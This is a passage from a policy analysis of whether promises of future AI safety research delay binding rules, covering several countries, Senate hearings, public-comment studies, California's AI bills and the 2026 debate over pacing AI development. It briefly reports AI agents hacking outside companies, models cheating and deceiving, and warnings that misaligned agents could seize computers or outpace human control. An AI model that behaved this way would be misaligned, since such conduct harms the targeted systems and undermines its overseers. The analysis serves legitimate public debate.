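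As of early December 2026, Britain had promised a binding rule and funded safety research, but had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Ministers had repeatedly answered calls for a law by pointing to AISI. There is no evidence that AISI or the Alignment Project was a reason for the delay, and the only reason the press reported was about relations with Washington.

### The United States

In May 2024, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy. They wanted Congress to gradually raise spending on non-military AI research and innovation to at least $32 billion a year. Safety was only a small part of that. On regulation, they mostly asked Senate committees to consider legislation, and critics complained that the roadmap had a lot of spending and few rules. In September 2023, two other senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had proposed licensing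 the most capable models.

Congress neither passed a licensing law nor provided the $32 billion. The roadmap therefore shows little beyond which proposal the senators were more willing to attach a dollar figure to. They did not say that research would make licensing unnecessary.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a binding requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, arguing that Biden's policies held back innovation.

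Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended some safety research, including a programme led by the military research agency DARPA to help people understand AI systems, control them and make them more robust. It also supported better ways of testing AI, but gave no budget for any of this work. It told federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give that state AI funding.

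Trump had revoked the reporting requirement six months before the plan, and his officials justified deregulation by the need to innovate and to beat China. They did not argue that DARPA would solve the problem first. The administration may have wanted the research and the deregulation for separate reasons, though someone reading only the plan could think the research was meant to replace the rules.

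The US AI Safety Institute is a closer link between research and resistance to rules. It was founded to study safety but later took on a role in opposing other countries' rules. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the task of guarding against what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI would also continue testing models under voluntary agreements with companies. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its funding was about $10 million a year, compared with the roughly $32 billion a year the senators had proposed.

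### Canada and Australia

Canada's government proposed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill. The act would have put duties on the developers and operators of "high-impact" AI systems. In April 2024, while Parliament was still considering it, the government announced C$2.4 billion for AI. This included C$50 million over five years for a safety institute and C$5.1 million for an office to enforce the act, so the government was evidently planning to have both the institute and binding rules.

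The institute opened in November 2024. Two months later, the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills, including the act. The act failed because of this political crisis, though the timing makes it look as if the institute replaced it. The next government could have reintroduced the act, but its AI minister, Evan Solomon, chose not to. He said that Canada should stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and make sure that its economy benefited from AI. His reason was economic and had little to do with the institute's research.

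Australia came closer to replacing binding rules with safety research. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 replaced them with existing laws and a new research body, the AI Safety Institute, which would receive about A$30 million to help the authorities keep up with the technology. But the institute was only part of the replacement, and the government was at least as concerned about burdening business.

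That arrangement lasted less than a year. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, called the institute "a national testing capability" and warned that models were already cheating and deceiving, according to Weatherall's *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). On 10 November the government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier developers. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and that a new regulator would enforce the requirements, which still need legislation.

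### The European Union has both

The European Union shows that a government can fund safety research and impose binding rules at the same time. The European Commission aims to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes, although little of this is for safety. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, though legislators have postponed some of its other duties.

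The EU funds some safety work because it needs expertise to enforce its AI law. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside experts who could help it assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Britain also hired experts, but gave them no rules to enforce.

| | Binding rule | Safety research or testing | What happened to the rule | Reason officials gave |
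|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Frontier AI bill, promised 2024 | AISI, Alignment Project | Not introduced by December 2026 | None for the first delay; later, existing law and AISI's evidence |
| United States | Reporting of safety tests, 2023 | CAISI, planned DARPA programme | Revoked January 2025 | Innovation |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 | Safety institute | Died January 2025 | Economic benefits, for not reviving it |
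| Australia | Mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Safety institute | Dropped December 2025; new rules announced November 2026 | Existing laws, with the institute's help |
| European Union | AI Act | Research programmes, AI Office contracts | In force, with some duties postponed | Does not apply |

### Do the institutes lead to rules?

Safety institutes may also make rules more likely by giving governments the expertise to write and enforce them. If recruiting and training experts takes two years and passing a law takes one, a government that starts both at once can enforce the law after two years, while one that passes the law before it starts hiring will need three. On this view, AISI was a sensible first step, but the argument gets weaker with time, and AISI is now three years old.

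The best British evidence for this view is a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November 2026. It warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". It also said of current safety techniques that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Ministers had cited the institute's research when asked about a law, and the institute was now telling the prime minister not to count on a technical solution arriving in time.

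Burnham published the letter the next day and called for an international agreement under which people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check developers' risk management. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A cyberattack influenced him as well as AISI. It had just forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and one commentator thought it took both the attack and the letter to make Burnham "truly exercised" about AI (The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

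The letter clearly helped change what the prime minister was asking for, but it has not yet changed the law. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign an agreement in November 2027. At home he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so these measures still depend on the companies' consent.

Australia's proposal is nearer to becoming law and would make direct use of safety institutes. The parliamentary committee that advised the government wants evaluators to have the same kind of access to a laboratory as its employees, and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of institutes. Such a rule would be very hard to enforce without existing institutes. But the government linked its announcement to the committee's advice, so the Australian institute's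 own findings may not have been what changed its mind.

Voluntary testing can also make an institute cautious about criticizing the companies whose models it tests, because those companies can withdraw them. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding for this reason. A legal duty to share safety test data, like the one Kyle described in 2024, would make this concern much less important.

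## Which arguments dominate hearings, lobbying and public comments?

Politicians and companies that oppose AI rules mostly argue in public that the rules would slow innovation, burden companies or help China. They seem to cite promised technical solutions much less often, but none of the main studies of hearings, news reports and public comments was designed to count them, so this comparison is based on how often people made similar arguments.

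### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. Three ideas kept recurring: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead it to protect the country's interests and values.

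Promised benefits resemble promised solutions because both depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. But a benefit such as a cure for cancer gives people a reason to want powerful AI without giving them a reason to expect it to be safe. Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

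Blumenthal did not expect companies to pause, because they were in a "gold rush", but he did not say that a pause would be wrong or unnecessary. He and Altman both wanted the government to license the most capable models, so Leach goes too far in concluding that neither was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

Leach also thinks senators took up these ideas from the technology industry, but the examples don't always show this. William Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first hearing.

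Leach gives no figures for how often each idea came up and is inconsistent about the number of witnesses. Leach counts 21 in the methods section but 16 in the findings, where ten are industry representatives. Those ten would be a majority only if the lower count is correct.

Promised solutions were not among Leach's three themes, but this is weak evidence that nobody offered them, because Leach was looking for shared ideas about AI in general. Leach treats Altman's defence of gradual release as an example of inevitability because Altman assumed that companies would build the technology. Someone counting promised solutions might have categorised the same passage differently.

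### Arguments in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting arguments. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules, or their enforcement, to serve its interests at the public's expense. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts about capture in AI and identified several channels of influence, including agenda-setting, academic research and media coverage. That study's list doesn't show which arguments companies make through these channels, so Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments, or "narratives", that people used to justify capture.

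They examined 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Narratives appeared in 49 of the articles, some of which contained more than one.

| Narrative | Claim | Articles out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | Rules hold back progress | 16 |
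| Red tape | Rules are excessive or out of date | 15 |
| National interest | The country will fall behind in the AI race | 12–15 |
| Competitiveness | Productivity and competitiveness matter more than oversight | 12 |
| Inconsistent rules | Rules are unclear or differ from place to place | 7 |
| First innovation, then regulation | Regulators should wait until the technology matures | Few |

The last narrative is the closest to a promised solution. People who use it accept that AI needs regulation but want to wait for the technology to mature. They don't necessarily claim that a safety technique is on its way, so promised solutions may have been even rarer than this narrative.

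The order of the more common narratives is uncertain. In the Reuters sample, the claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in ten articles and the competitiveness argument in six, so a few different articles could have reversed their order. Classifying the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article and recorded how companies had sought influence. Before they discussed their differences, they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

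The study also covers only what journalists reported. A journalist with room for one quotation may choose a company's line about China over its technical claim about alignment.

### Ten thousand comments on one plan

In public comments, companies make their arguments in their own words. In February 2025 the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should include, and received 10,068 responses. The request favoured some answers over others. According to NITRD, the federal research office that published the responses, the plan was partly meant to ensure that burdensome requirements "do not hamper private sector AI innovation".

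Copyright was the most common subject, ahead of safety and China. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent about 93% of the responses and that about 95% of those were about AI and copyright, so copyright accounted for nearly nine in ten of all responses. Most of the copyright responses were very short.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, then used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions of 721 organisations. Of these recommendations, 1,129 were about infrastructure such as data centres and power lines, 721 about security and 605 about gathering evidence of AI's risks. The last group included proposals to fund research into how AI models work and to make companies test their models. Many organisations wanted more safety research, but IFP's count doesn't show whether they wanted it instead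 of rules.

Frontier developers tended to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and America's role abroad, and to avoid discussing evidence about risks. This may help explain why promises of future solutions are uncommon. A company that promises to solve alignment admits that alignment is a problem. It can instead oppose a rule by warning about China, without discussing the danger the rule is meant to reduce.

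In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model give each of the same responses up to two of six labels, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". They also read 45 submissions themselves. They found that technology companies generally wanted American leadership and light regulation. Few of the industry's submissions called for strong safety measures, and Anthropic's was the main exception.

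None of the six labels was for promised solutions, and the competition argument was split between two. The instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but told the model to label comments that stressed American leadership as coming from national security hawks. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 85% of these labels, though both could have made the same mistakes.

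The two teams also disagreed about which comments to take seriously. Carvão and colleagues discarded 485 comments as off-topic, vague or unserious, while IFP considered more than 90% of comments from individuals non-substantive. Any percentage based on these responses depends heavily on that choice.

In the submissions that Carvão and colleagues read themselves, OpenAI warned that a "patchwork of regulations" could slow innovation. Two investment firms also objected: Andreessen Horowitz opposed rules based on "speculative fear", and True Ventures called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". These companies argued that rules would hurt business or that the danger is unproven, not that researchers will soon remove it. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that technology companies often stressed American leadership and presented it as part of a geopolitical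 contest.

### The competition argument

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Abiri describes the competition argument in detail and tries to refute it. Abiri calls the policy this argument supports the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules so that its companies can develop AI faster than a rival's, and plans to use the resulting lead to set rules later.

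Politicians and companies have made similar arguments about foreign competition. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the US should beat China by "outrac[ing] them in innovation", not by burdening developers with European-style regulations. OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause would only make America "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values, but three years later he called for pacing.

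Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the policy and rejects them all. The first is that a lead will last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so Abiri argues that a country would give up lasting safety for a brief advantage.

The second assumption is that rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. The third assumption is that a country is safer if it deregulates and wins. Abiri argues that weaker oversight would make it easier for hostile states to spread disinformation and for small groups to build biological weapons, and would increase the risk that companies deploy systems they can't control.

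The strongest reply is that even a short lead can matter. If the first country to build an AI that rapidly improves itself gains a decisive advantage, being a few months ahead at the right time could be enough. A rule in one country would also not stop a rival from building the same dangerous system. The country that held back would still face the danger and have less influence over what happened next.

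The shrinking gap supports both sides. It suggests that a lead is soon lost, as Abiri says, but also that America could not pause for long without falling behind. If it fell behind, it might catch up just as quickly, unless the rival had already gained a decisive advantage.

Abiri's case is stronger for incident reporting and model testing than for a pause. Those duties may slow a company little, and could even help it by making customers more confident. A pause is meant to slow development, so examples of industries that stayed healthy under regulation are weak evidence about how much harm it would do. Also, much of the research on whether regulation helps or hinders innovation is about environmental rules.

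China's own rules weaken the claim that any regulation means defeat. In July 2023 China dropped a plan to require a licence for every generative AI service before launch, apparently to help its industry. But it kept compulsory security assessments and made companies register their algorithms. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer the government's motives largely from public statements and rule changes.

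People also use competition with China to argue for rules. In its comments on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic cited national security threats in calling for stricter export controls on AI technology. It also said developers should have to test their systems if evidence showed that the systems posed critical national security risks. A study that counted every reference to China as opposition to regulation would therefore overstate that opposition.

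### How competition and a promised solution work together

Opponents of a pause can argue that competition makes delay harmful and that a promised technical solution will make it safe to move quickly. Together, these arguments can support their position even if neither would be enough alone.

Suppose a one-year pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points but raise the chance that a rival takes the lead by 20 points. For someone who considers losing the lead half as bad as a catastrophe, that 20-point increase is as bad as a 10-point increase in the chance of catastrophe. This is smaller than the 15-point reduction, so that person should support the pause.

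Now suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers will find a complete solution in time without a pause. The pause then helps only in the other 40% of cases, so its benefit falls to 6 points. This is less than the 10 points of harm, so the same person should now oppose the pause. Without the rival, a 6-point benefit would still justify the pause if it did no other harm, so the case for rejecting it in this example depends on both arguments.

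The arguments also undermine each other, because a race leaves less time for safety research. If racing cut the chance of finding a solution in time from 60% to 20%, the pause would again have a benefit of 12 points, which would outweigh its downsides. Someone who uses both arguments therefore has to explain why researchers would find the solution in time even during a race.

People who oppose a pause because of competition with China, and expect a future technical solution to make AI safe, also have to explain why China would use that solution. If China is so close behind that America can't risk a pause, it will soon have systems that are just as dangerous. A solution that only American companies used would not make those systems safe. People who distrust China too much to negotiate a joint pause may still be relying on it to adopt a safety technique voluntarily.

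IBM's comments on the AI Action Plan are the clearest documented example of combining the promise of future safety technology with an appeal to the technological race. In defending models with public weights, IBM said they would be key to "new technical breakthroughs that increase safety", according to Carvão and colleagues. Its example was self-destructing models, which are meant to become useless if someone tries to adapt them for harmful purposes. IBM also warned that overly restrictive rules on open-source AI would "only slow our ability to win this technological race".

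IBM objected to a particular kind of rule, not to regulation in general. Its two arguments are still in tension, because a rival can download an open model as easily as a safety researcher can. Anthropic and Amazon saw openness as a threat to national security and wanted tighter control over who gets powerful models.

### Frequency and influence

How often an argument appears depends mostly on who was speaking and what they thought would persuade their audience. The mix of speakers varies greatly between consultations. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that individuals sent 36% of the responses in Australia and companies about 24%. In America's AI Action Plan consultation, individuals sent about 93%. A count of all responses will therefore give companies' arguments much more weight in Australia than in America, even if companies say the same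 things in both countries.

Officials may also have suggested the argument. In January 2025, before the White House asked for comments, Trump ordered the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI. Companies that then stressed American leadership may have been repeating the administration, so the agreement between them doesn't show who persuaded whom. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, compared the comments with the finished plan and found that the plan went further than commenters had suggested on speeding up permits for data centres, partly by loosening environmental rules.

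Research on other American regulations suggests that public comments can influence agencies, but that the number of comments is a poor guide to their effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. Some studies found that agencies respond to both the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence. Others found that mass campaigns of near-identical comments have little measurable effect.

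Officials may cite a comment that changed nothing. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. He argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules from legal challenges.

In their own study, Tran and colleagues measured how much evidence commenters provide. They collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages from 40 federal consultations on AI and used a language model to find the sources each comment cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses.

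Many companies ask governments to base AI policy on evidence, so Tran and colleagues see a conflict between that request and the evidence the companies supply. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because trade associations often represent the same companies and cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues didn't record what each source was meant to support, so their figures can't show whether companies that promise safety breakthroughs back those promises with research, or how regulators respond if they do.

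Some of the most influential arguments may not appear in any public record. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The forum's members had searched for such cases, so 40% is probably too high for news coverage in general. The 3% measures how often Reuters reported lobbying rather than how often companies lobbied. Both samples would miss a promise made to a minister in private unless somebody disclosed it.

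## Which arguments decided the main disputes over rules and pauses?

An argument can be common without changing any decision. In five major disputes since 2024, the decision-makers gave their reasons in a veto message, a speech, a vote or a proposal for legislation. Here, a promised solution counts as decisive if the decision would probably have gone the other way without it, and as supporting if the decision-maker cited it alongside stronger reasons. Decision-makers do not always state their real reasons, so their later actions are also evidence.

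### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that took an exceptional amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

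Most of the industry opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive talented people out of California, and that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, objected on technical grounds, saying that developers would have to follow safety guidance that nobody had written yet.

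Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The bill also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model for anything risky. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but he rejected the argument about jurisdiction and said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

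In his message vetoing California's SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law must be adaptable because "strategies and solutions for addressing the risk of catastrophic harm are rapidly evolving", and he mentioned guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was then developing. This resembles an appeal to future technical solutions, but he was putting off one rule until people knew more, and did not claim that researchers would make rules unnecessary. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The bill's supporters thought even this delay was too risky. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

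Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, in the newsletter itbb, lists what legislators left out, including the power to shut models down and the outside audits. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, rather than the 72 hours SB 1047 would have allowed, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

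Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on his main stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, since both bills define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. There had been no breakthrough in alignment between the two decisions. The biggest change was that SB 53's duties cost companies much less, and Newsom praised the law for protecting the public while letting the industry thrive. Concern about slowing innovation therefore probably mattered more to the veto than he indicated in his veto message. He had also received advice from experts he convened after the veto, so he may have signed SB 53 partly because he knew more.

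### Blocking state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies and help China. Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei was among the critics.

The ban failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support. NYU Stern's *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025) quotes her as saying that until Congress passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy, "we can’t block states from making laws that protect their citizens". On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates how much senators agreed, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly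 going to fail. Blackburn's statement is better evidence of why the ban failed, and her reason was about who should protect people, not about technology.

That autumn, at Trump's request, House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill. Most Democrats and some Republicans resisted (Everett, 2025, *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*), and Congress left the ban out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. He said a single national framework would help America keep pace with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states.

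The day after the order, the legal scholar Frazier (2025) appealed to future technical solutions, which Trump had not given as a reason. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, he argued that experiments by AI laboratories are the key to finding new technical ways to reduce AI's flaws. He wanted Congress to let companies deploy new models and to stop states from enforcing laws based on the smallest possibility of existential disaster. He was using the case for iterative deployment against a particular set of rules. Frazier made it a condition that errors stay small, but many of the state laws he had in mind are meant to prevent large ones.

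By May 2026 the Justice Department had created the task force called for in the order, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that Congress override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. In exchange, a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena 2026, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

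### Europe's unfinished standards

Unfinished technical work played a more prominent role in the European Union. Under the AI Act, developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks decide on loans, must meet requirements for data quality, human oversight and other matters. Technical standards are supposed to explain in detail how to do this, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline.

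In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. They said unclear and overlapping rules would make Europe less competitive. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed that the duties start only once the standards and other guidance were ready, with final deadlines that would apply even if they weren't. Civil society groups objected that people would go without protections they had been promised.

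Legislators dropped the link to the standards and set fixed dates. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first duties were due, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Systems built into products that other safety laws already cover have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

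The missing standards were a problem, since a company that doesn't know how to comply may spend a lot of money on the wrong precautions. But the standards were already late when the Commission refused a delay in July 2025, so their lateness alone doesn't explain why the Commission changed its mind. The approaching deadline made the problem more urgent, and the Commission was also under pressure to make European companies more competitive. Unfinished technical work was at least an important reason for the delay, and may have been decisive.

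This is still not a promised solution in the usual sense, because standards help companies obey a rule, while someone who promises to solve alignment may be suggesting that the rule isn't needed. The delay also left in place the AI Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, where the alignment problem is most serious.

### The employees' letter

The pacing dispute began with the AI companies' own staff. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research,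 that this could push capabilities beyond people's ability to control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. About one in ten Anthropic employees signed, compared with about one in 30 at OpenAI.

The AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow down together. They did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, summarised the request as one for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

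Some signatories thought a slowdown would be needed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate one to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. A signatory at Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. That signatory saw the lack of such a test as a reason to be able to slow down.

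The request could still become another reason to put off a slowdown, because the tools for coordinating one do not exist yet. A company could sign the letter and keep building at full speed until someone else supplied them. The signatories named no deadline and no event that should trigger a slowdown. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the signatories had understated the danger, and he doubted that the "security measures" they wanted time to develop could restrain a self-improving superintelligence.

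Preparation is valuable, however, if the tools take a long time to build. If they take two years and the need for them arises at the arrival model's illustrative rate of 0.3 a year, the chance that the need comes before the tools are ready is 45% if work starts at once and 59% if it starts a year later. The letter is therefore best understood as preparation, provided that somebody starts the work. It would become a deferral if companies used the lack of tools as an excuse not to take steps they can take alone, such as OpenAI's pause of its largest training run that summer.

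Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, reached a similar conclusion. They read the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They found the evidence for the first claim strong enough to take seriously but not conclusive. METR estimates from a simple model that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, though shortages of computing power or data might keep progress from speeding up. Fist and Khan therefore recommended "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

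Fist and Khan's evidence included an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%. They treated the result as a sign that AI may soon speed up all AI research, which strengthens the case for being able to slow down. Other people cite results like this as a reason to expect AI to solve alignment.

### Amodei's essay and Trump's refusal

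Amodei (2026) went further than the employees' letter on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

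His case for slowing down depended on optimism about safety research. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking an agreement with China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

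Trump refused the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). He accepted that some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The same day he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

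Trump cited competition most often, but his disbelief in the danger would have been reason enough. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control doesn't need a promised solution. Trump came closest to offering one when he suggested that winning the race would help address the risks, as reported in Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), but he didn't explain how.

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium mainly on the grounds that China would overtake America. He also said he would like technology companies to take the lead in creating safer AI, which is a little closer to an argument from future technical solutions because it assumes the companies can do it. David Sacks left the decision to slow down to the companies, so his argument didn't depend on a forecast about alignment. He also suspected the companies of wanting to limit their liability.

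Opponents of Trump's position were also divided. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reported that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries urged immediate action, while his colleague Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on self-improving AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The export controls that Amodei proposed to protect America's lead thus made an agreement with China harder to reach.

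### The White House Accord

Trump responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

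The signatories based the agreement on the idea that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time (quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*), but set no date or condition for doing so. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

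The accord takes a technical solution for granted. In its first layer, the companies promised controls to ensure that their models don't hack or access computer systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently failed to prevent this, and no one had shown a reliable way to prevent it in more capable models. But neither Trump nor the executives argued that a binding law was unnecessary because this problem would soon be solved. They relied instead on the companies' promises and on outside audits.

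AI companies' record on past safety promises is a reason for caution. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House starting in 2023, and researchers later gave them an average score of 52% for compliance, itbb reports. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft.

In May, Trump had rejected an even milder measure, an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models for up to 90 days before release. He had been about to sign it. Zuckerberg and Musk spoke to him, Sacks told officials the order was unnecessary, and the White House cancelled the signing ceremony. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In June he signed an order directing officials to develop a voluntary framework with the companies, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"*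 (2026).

### The reasons side by side

The table shows what part each reason played for the people who made the decision. A reason that only others gave counts as absent.

| Decision | Promised solution | Competition | Cost to innovation | Legal jurisdiction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 vetoed, 2024 | Supporting: safety methods still evolving | Absent | Supporting, probably stronger than stated | Rejected | Main stated reason: size is a poor guide to risk |
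| SB 53 signed, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Main: lighter duties let the industry grow | Supporting: no federal law | Public safety |
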